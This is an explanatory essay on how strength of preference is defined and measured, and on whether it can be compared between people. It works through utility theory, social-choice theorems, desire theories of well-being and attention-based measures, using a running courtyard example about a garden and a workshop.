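# Measuring and Comparing the Strength of Preferences Across People

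## Why a ranking does not show how much someone cares

Strength of preference is how much more a person wants one option than another. Economists, philosophers and psychologists study it because many decisions involve conflicting wishes, and a list of who prefers what does not show how much each person stands to gain or lose.

Ana and Ben are neighbours whose landlord will pay for either a garden or a workshop in their courtyard. Ana prefers the garden and Ben prefers the workshop, so a vote ends in a tie. The landlord then learns that Ana has wanted a garden for years, while Ben would use the workshop once or twice a summer. To break the tie on this basis, the landlord has to judge that Ana's preference is stronger than Ben's, and neither the vote nor the two rankings contain that information.

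### From rankings to numbers

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and concerns one thing relative to another. "Ana prefers the garden to the workshop" states a preference in this sense, but "Ana likes gardens" does not, because it makes no comparison.

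Theorists usually assume that a person's preferences meet two conditions. Completeness requires that, of any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A. Completeness is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Anyone who meets both conditions can rank a finite list of options from worst to best and give each option a number, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. This set of numbers is called a utility function.

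Economists call utility ordinal when the order of the numbers carries information but the size of the gaps between them does not. If the landlord adds a bicycle shed to the list and Ana ranks the garden first, the shed second and the workshop third, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences. So do 100, 2 and 1, and 100, 99 and 1.

Economists settled on such a thin notion because of a measurement problem. Earlier writers largely took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the objection with drinks. Someone who chooses tea over coffee shows that tea has the greater utility for her, and another choice may rank coffee above milk, but it is hard to see how such choices could establish that one drink has twice the utility of another.

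Ordinal numbers also aren't enough for decisions that involve chance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, one gamble offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 versus 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but now the second gamble has the higher average, 5 versus 3.

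### What gambles add

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to get more than an order from a person's preferences by including gambles among the things she ranks.

To measure how good the shed is for Ana, we assign utility 0 to the workshop, her worst option, and 1 to the garden, her best. We then offer her a choice between the shed for certain and a gamble that yields the garden with probability *p* and the workshop otherwise. She takes the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and the shed when it is close to 0. At some value in between, say *p* = 3/4, she finds the two equally good. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, so this gamble's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The shed's utility is therefore also 3/4. If she had found them equally good at *p* = 1/10 instead,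 the shed would have been only slightly better for her than the workshop, but her ranking of the three options would have been the same.

These numbers are cardinal utilities, meaning that their differences can be compared within one person. For Ana, the step from workshop to shed is three times the step from shed to garden. The method assumes that she values a gamble at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supported this assumption by proving that numbers of this kind can represent a person's preferences over gambles if those preferences meet a few conditions beyond completeness and transitivity. One condition is that someone who prefers the garden to the shed also prefers a gamble between the two to the shed for certain. There is a separate dispute over whether the numbers measure only how much Ana wants the shed or partly reflect her attitude to risk.

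The scale's zero and unit remain arbitrary. Ana's workshop could have been at 1 and her garden at 5, which would have put the shed at 4. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant is called rescaling, and it leaves the preferences unchanged, including those over gambles. Temperature scales are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of two equal steps in Celsius, from 27 to 29 degrees and from 41 to 43. The steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, which has a different zero and a smaller degree. A known formula converts Celsius into Fahrenheit because both scales measure the same thing, but Ana's and Ben's preferences provide no formula for converting her scale into his.

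### Why two people's numbers do not add up

Rescaling Ana's utilities is harmless when she chooses only for herself, because she makes the same choices either way. But when her utilities are added to Ben's, rescaling either person's numbers can change which option has the higher total. Suppose Ana's utilities are 10 for the garden and 0 for the workshop, and Ben's are 0 and 6. The garden's total is 10 and the workshop's is 6. If Ben's numbers are doubled to 0 and 12, he still prefers the workshop and accepts the same gambles as before, but the workshop now has the higher total, 12 to 10.

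Including the shed makes the problem worse. Ana's utility for the shed is 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose Ben finds it as good as a one-in-three chance of the workshop and a two-in-three chance of the garden, which puts it at 2 on his original scale. The totals then depend on the multiplier as follows.

| Ben's numbers multiplied by | Garden | Shed | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 6 |
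| 1.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 12 |

Each option wins in one row. A landlord who picks the multiplier without a reason has picked the winner without a reason.

Two people who rank options in the same order may still differ in how much they care about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory imagines two travellers who both prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Both also find Bangkok as good as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Yet one may have always dreamed of going to Cardiff, while the other merely dislikes it least. This difference could remain even if they had the same preferences over every possible option, including gambles. The entry concludes that utility functions permit no meaningful comparison between people "absent further assumptions". The argument does not rule out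 that one traveller wants Cardiff far more than the other does, or that some other kind of evidence could establish this, though the economist Lionel Robbins denied in the 1930s that such comparisons had any scientific basis.

The landlord also doesn't need an exact conversion. If the only options are the garden and the workshop, the garden has the higher total as long as the multiplier on Ben's numbers is below 10/6, or about 1.67. Knowing that the multiplier lies between 0.5 and 1.5 would therefore be enough to choose between them. The economist Amartya Sen calls this kind of rough comparison partial comparability. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999), he observed that people can readily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans who suffered from it together lost, without being able to match everyone's utilities one to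 one.

### Levels and units

Someone who says "Ana cares more" can confuse two claims. A level comparison is a claim that one person is better off than another. A unit comparison is a claim that one person gains more from a change than another gains or loses. Ben might be worse off than Ana whatever the landlord builds, but still lose very little if the landlord chooses the garden.

The aim of a decision determines which comparison it requires. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1998), which announced Sen's prize, contrasts two principles. Utilitarians judge a state of society by the sum of everyone's utility, so they have to compare differences in utility across people. Under John Rawls's principle, only the position of whoever is worst off matters, so applying it requires comparing levels of utility.

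In the courtyard example, adding a constant to one person's numbers doesn't affect which option has the higher total, but it can change which option is better for the worst-off person. The original numbers for the garden and the workshop were 10 and 0 for Ana, and 0 and 6 for Ben. Adding 1 to both of Ana's numbers raises the totals to 11 for the garden and 7 for the workshop. The garden still leads by 4, as it would with any other constant. Before the addition, the worst-off person had 0 under either option. Afterward, the worst-off person has 0 with the garden (Ben) and 1 with the workshop (Ana), so a rule that helps the worst off selects the workshop. If the 1 is added to Ben's numbers instead, the same rule selects the garden.

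Conversely, we can compare people's levels if their numbers share only a common order, but comparing totals requires a common unit. In the middle row of the table, the garden gives Ana 10 and Ben 0, while the shed gives them 7.5 and 3. The shed has the higher total and is also better for whoever is worst off. If we square all the numbers, the garden gives 100 and 0, and the shed gives 56.25 and 9. The shed is still better for the worst-off person, because squaring non-negative numbers preserves their order. But the garden now has the higher total, at 100 compared with 65.25.

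The economists d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, turned this contrast into a pair of theorems. They considered a planner who knows everyone's utility function and has to rank the options for the group. Three requirements apply throughout:

- The ranking of any set of options depends only on utilities within that set.
- An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
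- It makes no difference which person has which utilities.

If the planner can compare gains in utility between people but not levels of utility, the only rule that meets the requirements is to add up utilities. If the planner can compare levels but not gains, and the rule must also ignore people who are indifferent between all the options and not always side with the best off, the only rule left is leximin. Leximin selects the option that is better for the worst-off person and, in a tie, the one that is better for the next worst off.

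D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the sum of utilities takes no account of how utility is distributed, and they trace this to the assumption that people's utility levels cannot be compared. They call leximin extreme because the worst-off person's preference prevails even against everyone else's combined.

Measuring each person's preferences more precisely does not remove the need to compare them between people. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of mild conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. Sen reports that this impossibility remains when cardinal utilities replace the rankings, but disappears when utility levels can be compared between people, even if the utilities are only ordinal. Some rules avoid stated comparisons by giving up one of Arrow's other conditions. The Borda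 count, for instance, awards points by rank. It gives the three courtyard options 2, 1 and 0 points for Ana's ranking and 0, 1 and 2 for Ben's, so every option scores 2. It also treats one place in her ranking as equal to one place in his, which is close to comparing how strongly they care. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) concedes that collective choice can do without comparisons of welfare in a narrow sense, but argues that it needs them in a broader one.

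### Who needs the comparison

Votes are a poor guide to dividing a scarce good. Sen uses the example of dividing a cake when each person wants only a larger share. If three people start with 50, 50 and 0 percent, the first and third can outvote the second for 60, 0 and 40. The second and third can then vote for 0, 30 and 70, after which the first and second can restore the original split. Majority voting can therefore cycle through these divisions without ever taking into account who is hungry. Sen regards voting as natural for elections and committees, but inadequate for judging welfare, because it leaves out people who do not vote and gives no direct way of comparing one person's well-being with another's.

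Public policy raises the same problem on a larger scale. A new road may save thousands of drivers a few minutes each and keep a few households awake at night. Cost-benefit analysis converts both effects into money and adds them up, but this doesn't settle whether a pound means the same to everyone. AI developers face a similar problem when they train one system on many people's choices between possible answers. Where those people disagree, the training method gives some weight to each of them, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately.

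To say that Ana's preference is stronger than Ben's, and to act on it, a person has to take five steps.

1. Choose a definition of "stronger", since a wide gap between utilities, a powerful motive and an intense feeling need not coincide.
2. Choose a measure that fits the definition. Candidates include what a preference wins in competition for a person's attention, the effort or punishment she will accept for its sake, the money or votes she will spend, and the rating she gives in a survey.
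3. Decide whether the evidence warrants any comparison between people, or only comparisons within each of them.
4. Put the people on one scale by means of a normalisation, a rule that fixes the scale of each person's utility function so that the numbers can be added.
5. Use the result, either to judge which outcome is better for the group or to train a machine on what people want.

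## What it can mean to prefer something more strongly

Strength of preference matters even when only one person's interests are at stake. Desire-satisfaction theories of well-being hold that someone's life goes better for her when she gets what she wants. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that such a theory can't simply count satisfied desires. Suppose Ana badly wants a good job and mildly wants a new bicycle. Each would satisfy one desire, so a count treats them as equal improvements to her life. Using the percentage of her desires that are satisfied has the same problem, because either one would satisfy half of them.

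The usual fix is to replace desires with preferences. Ana prefers having the job without the bicycle to having the bicycle without the job, so the job is better for her. This gets the order right but doesn't show how much better the job is. For that we need a definition of strength. Some definitions are based on comparisons a person makes between gambles or between differences between options. Others identify strength with a state of mind, such as a craving or a judgement, or with a disposition to choose.

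### Gambles and the dislike of risk

One definition uses the gamble-based utilities that put the shed three-quarters of the way up Ana's scale. How much more she wants one option than another is the difference between their utilities. The definition is attractive because choices alone are enough to produce cardinal numbers.

A person's choices between gambles can reflect their attitude to risk as well as the strength of their preferences. Suppose Ana refuses a coin toss in which she would either win or lose $100, a fair bet because its average payoff is zero. Perhaps extra money is worth less to her the more she has. If winning would improve her situation by 8 units and losing would worsen it by 10, the bet would leave her 1 unit worse off on average. Or perhaps a gain and a loss of $100 would each change her situation by 9 units, and she just dislikes risk. Her refusal fits both explanations,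 and in both cases the gamble method assigns a smaller utility gap to the gain than to the loss.

The same doubt applies to the shed's number. Ana's desire for the shed may be only halfway between her desire for the workshop and her desire for the garden, and she may insist on a three-in-four chance of the garden before giving up the shed because she dislikes risk.

Economists have long known of this problem. *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (Gerasimou 2019) cites Arrow, who warned in 1951 that gamble-based utilities reflect "the tastes of individuals for gambling", and Paul Schoemaker, who wrote in 1982 that they mix strength of preference with attitude to risk. Not everyone accepts the objection. Bernoulli's hypothesis is the claim that ratios between differences in these utilities are also ratios between differences in well-being. Greaves and Lederman report that Sen and John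 Weymark contest it, while John Broome and Greaves herself defend it.

Small bets make it hard to believe that the falling value of money explains every refusal, with no role for dislike of risk. Suppose Ana would refuse an even chance of losing $50 or gaining $55 at any level of wealth she is likely to reach. If the falling value of money is the only cause, the next $55 must be worth less to her than the last $50. A dollar at the top of that $105 range is therefore worth less than 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. The same reduction recurs every $105, so after 48 repetitions, or $5,040, an extra dollar is worth about a hundredth of what it was worth at the start.

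The forum post *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* applies this kind of reasoning to an imaginary man, Neville, who has $15,000. Losing $1,500 would cost him at least 2,937 units of utility, while gaining $5,040 would add at most 1,143, and each dollar after that would add almost nothing. On these numbers, Neville would have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,500 or gaining $150,000, though hardly anyone would refuse that bet. The post concludes that expected utility is a ridiculous model of how people treat small bets. This objection is more serious than the one about mixing strength with risk, because if it is right, gamble-based numbers don't even describe people's choices accurately.

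A more moderate position keeps expected utility but distinguishes two influences on a person's attitude to risk. Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that this attitude depends partly on the value of extra money to her and partly, and independently, on her attitude to "pure risk". Many economists believe instead that, within the theory, aversion to risk and the falling value of money have to go together. On Alaoui and Penta's view, the gaps between Ana's utilities might still contain information about how strong her preferences are, but her refusal of the coin toss can't show how much of each gap reflects that strength. We would also need other evidence about how she feels about risk as such.

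### An ordering of differences

We could also leave out chance and ask Ana whether she prefers the garden to the shed more than she prefers the shed to the workshop. Gerasimou's example is a parent who prefers School A to School B more than they prefer School C to School D. People make such statements easily, often without being able to say how much stronger one preference is than the other.

Gerasimou's model turns them into an ordering of differences. It gives each pair of options a number, *s*(*a*, *b*), which meets three conditions:

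- *s*(*a*, *b*) is at least as large as *s*(*c*, *d*) exactly when the person prefers *a* to *b* at least as much as she prefers *c* to *d*.
- *s*(*a*, *b*) is positive if she prefers *a* to *b*, zero if she finds them equally good and negative if she prefers *b*.
- If she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *s*(*a*, *c*) is at least as large as *s*(*a*, *b*) and at least as large as *s*(*b*, *c*).

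The last condition is the consistency condition. If Ana prefers the garden to the shed and the shed to the workshop, her preference for the garden over the workshop must be at least as strong as either of those. The later paper *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* (Gerasimou, 2020) makes this slightly stricter by requiring her preference for the garden over the workshop to be stronger than both when neither of the first two comparisons is a tie.

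The condition does not require the strengths of the two smaller steps to add up to the strength of the combined one. Differences between utilities must add up, which rules out some orderings that look sensible. Suppose the landlord might also leave the courtyard as bare paving, Ana's last choice, and she orders the six differences as follows.

| Ana's preference | Position, from weakest to strongest |
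|---|---|
| Garden over paving | 6 |
| Shed over paving | 5 |
| Garden over workshop | 4 |
| Shed over workshop | 3 |
| Garden over shed | 2 |
| Workshop over paving | 1 |

This ordering has the same structure as one of Gerasimou's examples. It meets the consistency condition, but no utility function for the four options can produce it. Ana prefers the garden to the shed more strongly than she prefers the workshop to paving. If these strengths were gaps between utilities, we could add the gap between the shed and the workshop to both sides, and her preference for the garden over the workshop would have to be stronger than her preference for the shed over paving. But in her ordering, the preference for the shed over paving is stronger.

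Whether Ana has made a mistake depends on what strength is. If it is like distance along a road, her answers can't all be true and she should revise them. Gerasimou doubts that it is like distance and cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 saw no reason why anyone's comparisons should obey such a rule. An idea from psychology also supports this doubt. Perception may work like a pair of scales that tips toward the heavier object without displaying a weight. Someone who accepts this idea will be wary of treating strength as a quantity at all.

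However, the numbers are only ranks. A preference at position 6 isn't necessarily twice as strong as one at position 3, and we can't tell from Ana's answers whether one large improvement outweighs two small ones. This is true even when some utility function fits her answers. For example, utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for three options put the three differences in the same order as utilities of 10, 7 and 0, but the larger of the two smaller differences is 1.5 times the other in the first case and about 2.3 times the other in the second.

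Comparing two people requires a further assumption. Gerasimou proposes that whoever ranks a difference higher in their ordering has the stronger preference. The proposal requires that neither ordering contain ties, so that both have the same number of positions. In Gerasimou's example, Fan 1 values tickets for three football matches at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, and Fan 2 values them at $100, $40 and $20. The difference between the first two matches is $500 for Fan 1 and $60 for Fan 2. But it is the smallest of Fan 1's three differences and the second smallest of Fan 2's, so by this standard Fan 2 prefers the first match to the second more strongly. Gerasimou uses such comparisons to choose between ways of allocating goods.

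If the orderings are all we know about the two fans, Gerasimou sees no good reason to treat them unequally. But even a person who barely cares about football has a largest difference, and it gets the same rank as the largest difference of someone who has been saving for the final for years. Using ranks corrects for Fan 1's greater wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much the two fans care about the whole list.

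### Felt pull, judgement and choice

A strong preference could be any of several things, and gambles and orderings of differences don't settle which. When Ben says he would love a workshop, he may mean that he expects to enjoy it. He may feel drawn to it, as a hungry person feels drawn to food, or judge it the best use of the courtyard, or just be disposed to pick it when the landlord asks. Pleasure, felt desire, judgement of value and disposition to choose usually occur together, so it is easy to treat any one of them as a measure of the others.

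In addiction, how strongly someone feels drawn to something can differ from how much she enjoys it and whether she judges it better. A drug user may crave a drug intensely, no longer get much pleasure from it and believe that it would be better to stop. She strongly prefers taking it if strength means felt pull, but prefers to abstain if it means what she judges better, and she may choose either on a given occasion. Conversely, someone with motivational anhedonia may feel no pull toward things that she would still enjoy. Estimates of a craving's strength based on the pleasure of satisfying it will therefore sometimes be badly wrong.

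Strength means something different for each kind of preference. A felt desire is stronger the more it draws a person toward or away from something, and one proposal is to measure this by how strongly it holds her attention. A judgement of value is stronger the more she believes is at stake, and trade-offs can show how much that is. For example, she might judge a 10 percent chance of dying tomorrow to be better than a lifetime of severe pain. She can make this judgement without feeling any craving at the time, and she may never face the choice.

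In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) contrasts choice with felt pull. He borrows a case from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a country walk after a morning's work. A deeply depressed acquaintance sends a note asking him to come round, and he goes with a sinking heart. Nobody forced him, so in one sense he must have wanted the visit more than the walk. But he could also naturally say that he didn't want to visit at all. Heathwood concludes that "want" is ambiguous between a behavioural sense, in which we want whatever we are disposed to try to get, and what he calls the genuine-attraction sense, in which we want only what appeals to us.

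In the behavioural sense, the strength of a person's desires depends on what she would choose in hypothetical situations. What she would choose first is what she wants most, and what she would choose if that were unavailable is what she wants next. As Heathwood observes, this seems to yield only a ranking. In the genuine-attraction sense, strength is how much a prospect appeals to her, and she can freely act against her strongest desire.

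A preference can be very strong in one sense and almost absent in the other. In an example Heathwood takes from Fred Feldman, a woman named Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She agrees but feels nothing, since dinosaurs are extinct. Her behavioural desire not to be eaten is still very strong, because she would give up almost anything else she wants that day to avoid it. If benefit depended on strength in this sense, overhearing the remark would have greatly improved her day by giving her a very strong desire that was certain to be satisfied.

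Heathwood gives a similar example that covers a longer period, in which a smoker resists intense cravings for a month because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. Throughout the month he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, yet he would call it miserable. A theory that measures his welfare by what he chose implies that the month went well for him. Heathwood's alternative counts only genuine attraction, so it implies that the month went badly, even if giving up cigarettes is good for him in the long run.

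Economists have favoured the behavioural sense partly because choices are observable. Heathwood accepts that genuine attraction is harder to measure, but replies that making welfare easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare more likely to be true. Choices are also a limited guide to strength. Defining strength as how reliably a person picks one option over another would give more than a bare order. But as Gerasimou notes, following earlier critics, it would also make preferring $5 to nothing as strong as preferring $5,000 to nothing for almost everyone, since almost everyone always picks the money in both cases.

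Heathwood also considers a being that has only behavioural desires. It plays chess, tries to win and usually does, but winning doesn't appeal to it and losing doesn't bother it. He compares it to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and to a man imagined by the philosopher Warren Quinn who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, for no reason and with no interest in the result. Heathwood argues that winning does not benefit a being that truly doesn't care about it. He suspects that people who think otherwise are picturing someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings.

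This is a good argument against measuring welfare by dispositions to choose, but it doesn't show that felt attraction is the only alternative. The chess player has no feelings about winning, and by stipulation it isn't invested in its goals in any other way. Many people would hesitate to say that nothing matters to a different being that has no feelings but sincerely judges some outcomes to be better than others. One could also object that steadily pursuing a goal is already a minimal way of judging it worthwhile, so even the chess player cares a little.

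Suppose Ana has no longing for a garden, but has concluded that the children in the building need one. Her preference is weak as a felt pull but may be strong as a judgement. Heathwood's view implies that the garden would not benefit her much, which seems right. That doesn't mean the landlord should ignore her judgement, since he may want to know what his tenants think is worth doing as well as what would make their own lives better. If he only wants to predict whether she will come to a meeting about the courtyard, he needs to know how disposed she is to act.

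### Degrees of desire and a natural zero

Greaves and Lederman's usual repair replaced desires with preferences to deal with strength. We can instead treat degree of desire as more basic than preference. On this approach, Ana ranks the job above the bicycle because she wants the job to a high degree and the bicycle to a low one.

This would suit many theories of well-being. Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all desire theorists would agree that satisfying a stronger desire brings a greater benefit. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* goes further and finds it plausible that the benefit is proportional to the desire's strength. On that view, if someone hopes that her tulips survived the winter, their survival makes her life better in proportion to how much she wanted it. But proportions make sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero, such as length,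 and not on one like the Celsius scale.

Indifference offers a natural zero for measuring desire. Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa use a similar starting point to define goodness. They begin with states of affairs that are neither better nor worse than their absence, and call anything better than one of these good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts their proposal with that of philosophers who define a good state of affairs as one that is better than its own absence. On Chisholm and Sosa's approach, applied to desire, if Ana doesn't care whether the courtyard gate is green, her degree of desire for a green gate is 0. She has a positive degree of desire for anything she prefers to a green gate and is averse to anything she likes less.

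Fixing the zero leaves only the unit of the scale free to choose. Ana's earlier numbers were 10 for the garden, 7.5 for the shed and 0 for the workshop. If she is indifferent to having a workshop, these numbers already measure her degrees of desire, and she wants the garden a third more than the shed. If the point of indifference lies 5 units lower, her numbers become 15, 12.5 and 5, and she wants the garden only a fifth more. The gaps between the numbers are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart from the gaps alone.

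In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, how far something lies above zero depends partly on how likely the person thinks it is. Jeffrey assigns 0 to anything that is bound to be true, such as "either there will be a garden or there won't". Ana's degrees of desire for having a garden and for not having one, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must therefore average 0. Suppose having a garden is 10 units better for her than not having one. If she thinks the chances are even, having it is at 5 and not having it is at −5. If a hint from her landlord then leads her to think a garden is 90 percent likely, having it falls to 1 and not having it falls to −9, although she wants a garden as much as before. So in Jeffrey's theory we should measure the strength of a desire by the distance between getting the thing and not getting it, rather than by how far the thing lies above zero.

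A natural zero also allows a modest comparison between people. If Ana wants the garden and Ben would rather not have it, her degree is positive and his is negative, and no choice of units can change that. But if both want the garden, we can't tell from the zero alone who wants it more, because it doesn't supply a common unit.

The table sets out what each definition allows.

| Strength as | Within one person | Between people |
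|---|---|---|
| Gap between gamble-based utilities | How many times larger one difference is than another, if attitude to risk plays no part | Nothing without a common unit |
| Position in an ordering of differences | Which of two differences is larger, but not by how much | Whose difference ranks higher, if equal ranks mean equal strength |
| Felt pull | Which prospect attracts or repels her more | Whose pull is greater, if it has a common measure such as attention |
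| Judgement of value | How much better she believes one option is, as far as her trade-offs show it | Whose stakes are higher, if both people judge by the same standard |
| Disposition to choose | The order in which she would choose | Who would choose what, but not who cares more |
| Degree of desire with a natural zero | How many times more she wants one thing than another, if the zero stays fixed | Who wants a thing and who is averse to it, but not who wants it more |

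## Strength measured by what a preference wins in competition for attention

People who badly want something find it hard to think about anything else. Ana loses her place in the letter she is writing when she hears the word "garden" through an open window, while Ben can discuss the workshop for ten minutes and then forget about it until the next meeting. Some writers define the strength of a preference as its success in competing for something scarce in the mind, either attention or control over what the person does next. Strength would then be a fact about how a mind works, which we might hope to find out for Ana and Ben separately and then compare.

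### How signals compete

More information reaches our senses than we can use at once. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Attention* describes experiments in which people heard two streams of speech and repeated one aloud. They could report little about the other stream beyond basic features such as its pitch. The psychologist Donald Broadbent proposed in 1958 that hearing has a bottleneck, so the brain has to select what gets through. But listeners don't fully control this selection, and hearing their own name in the ignored stream could capture their attention.

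Attention also amplifies what it selects. *Spatiotemporal normalization incentivizes selective attention across space and time* (Chapman and Denison, 2026) describes models in which attention boosts a signal before the brain scales signals down by division. In a simplified version, two signals have sizes 6 and 4, and the brain divides each by their sum, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. If attention doubles the first signal to 12, the results are 0.75 and 0.25, so the second signal loses influence even though its original size hasn't changed.

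Psychologists disagree about whether attention is scarce. *Imagine No Resources* argues that the effects of extra load on people's performance, which researchers commonly read as evidence of limited capacity, also follow from models with unlimited capacity. It treats attention as the selection of information that serves a person's goals, through amplification and division like those in the example. Rosenholtz, in *Visual attention in crisis*, proposes that a limit on the complexity of tasks could account for much of what vision scientists attribute to attention. Chapman, Addleman and Störmer (2025), in *In defense of attention*, reply that the concept is sound. Much of this dispute doesn't affect an account of strength, which needs one signal to lose when another gains. The example meets this condition even though it contains no store of attention that could run out.

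People's wants and fears influence which signals get their attention. Motivational salience is the pull that a wanted or feared thing has on attention. For example, a hungry person notices the smell of bread, and someone who is afraid of dogs notices a distant bark.

### Attention, resistance and brain elections

Stijn Bruers, in *Why only conscious preferences matter*, defines the strength of a preference as how strongly a being tends to pay attention to it. He thinks of a preference as a signal that carries information about a goal, and the preference is strong if the mind greatly amplifies this signal when the goal is at stake. Most people rarely think about staying alive, but in a dangerous situation the danger, the fear and the wish to survive all take over their attention. Similarly, the preference to avoid severe pain is stronger than the preference to avoid slight pain because the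 mind amplifies its signal more.

Bruers combines this definition with Michael Graziano's attention schema theory. According to Graziano, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention to help control it, and we experience this model as awareness. Bruers concludes that a being without an attention mechanism isn't conscious and that all its preferences have zero strength. On this view, a thermostat may have the goal of heating a room to 20 degrees, but any preference it has for that temperature has zero strength.

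We can also measure a felt desire by how well it holds a person's attention against deliberate attempts to direct it elsewhere. We could ask Ana and Ben to add up columns of figures while the landlord discusses the courtyard in the next room, and count how many extra mistakes each of them makes. This measure can give a different result from the amount of attention a desire receives. Ana might think about the garden all afternoon because she has nothing else to do, but stop as soon as the phone rings.

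Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, instead describes a competition for control of action. He compares a decision to an election in which neurons and larger parts of the brain push for different actions and the coalition with more support wins. Someone who is tired but wants to reply to an online comment may have 55 percent of the votes for replying and 45 percent for sleep. Her preference for replying is weak because its net support is only 10 percent. If her hand is in scalding water, an overwhelming majority of the votes are for pulling it out, so that preference is strong.

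Such votes might not match what a person does. Tomasik imagines a mind in which the message from the emotional centre is reversed before it reaches the motivational centre, so the mind seeks out its own suffering. Its behaviour would suggest a preference for suffering, even though the original votes were overwhelmingly against it. He also considers a person who refuses to be kicked in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, although her neurons would, on the whole, vote to accept. He feels intuitively that nobody should force the trade on her, and adds that an outsider's reading of her brain could easily be less accurate than her own view of what she wants.

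### Looking and choosing

If attention reflects strength of preference, people should look longer at what they want more. Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026), in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*, tracked the eyes of 72 people in one study and 50 in another while each made several hundred choices between pairs of lotteries. In some blocks people could only win money, and in others they could only lose it. In the first study, each lottery appeared as 100 dots, whose colours represented the chances of winning $10, losing $10 or neither. In the second, the amounts and chances appeared as numbers.

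In both studies, people looked longer at the lottery with the better average payoff. They were also more likely to choose the lottery they had looked at longer, even after the researchers corrected for the difference in payoffs. This was as true of losses as of gains, which is surprising under the standard model of how attention affects choice. In that model, a person gathers evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead, and she counts only a fraction of the value of the option she isn't looking at. Suppose that fraction is one half. If both options are worth 1, looking at the left one gives it an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both are worth −1, looking at the left one gives it −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so she should be drawn towards the other option. Eum and colleagues did not find this reversal.

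The researchers explain the result by proposing that people rescale values before comparing them, with the worst lottery in a block getting 0 and the best getting 1, so even losses count as positive. Response times support this explanation, because people chose faster between two small losses than between two large ones, as rescaling predicts. The standard model predicts the opposite. When the researchers fitted a model with rescaled values, the option a person wasn't looking at counted for between 72 and 83 percent of its value on average.

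These findings make gaze a doubtful measure of strength. In the first study, looking at a lottery gave it an advantage that didn't depend on its value and was about as large as the effect of a typical difference in value. If attention helps produce a choice in this way, the attention an option receives is not simply a sign of how much the person already wanted it. Eum and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether attention causes choices at all. In the second study, gaze depended partly on the layout of the screen. People looked longer at the lottery on the right even when both had the same average payoff, but they weren't more likely to choose it.

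Rescaling would cause a further problem if it also occurred with much larger stakes. A $4 loss, halfway between losses of $2 and $6, would get the value 0.5, and so would a $400 loss halfway between losses of $200 and $600. The two might attract the same attention, though almost everyone would much rather avoid the $400 loss. We could then compare how much attention options get within one set, but not across sets, even for a single person.

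The other options on the list can also affect what a person attends to. *Selective Integration* reviews evidence that people gather information about a choice with limited attention, which favours whatever is consistent with their current goal. The theory is meant to explain why adding a decoy, or asking people to reject options instead of accepting them, can change what they choose. If the landlord adds a bicycle shed to the list, Ana may attend more or less to the garden without any change in how much she wants it.

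A strong pull can also escape notice. The psychologists Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge reported that happy or angry faces, shown too briefly for people to see consciously, affected how much of a drink people then consumed. The participants didn't realise that anything had changed how much they wanted it. Asking people what has been on their minds would therefore miss some of what motivates them.

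### Share or total

Suppose a perfect scanner could count the units in each person's brain that weigh for and against an option. Ana's brain has 1,000 units that weigh for or against the garden, and Ben's has 100 that weigh for or against the workshop.

| | For | Against | Margin in units | Margin as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, garden | 550 | 450 | 100 | 10% |
| Ben, workshop | 90 | 10 | 80 | 80% |

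Ana's preference is stronger if we measure strength by the total margin, but Ben's is stronger if we measure it by the share. We already have all the information about the votes from the scanner, so we can't determine which measure is right by counting further.

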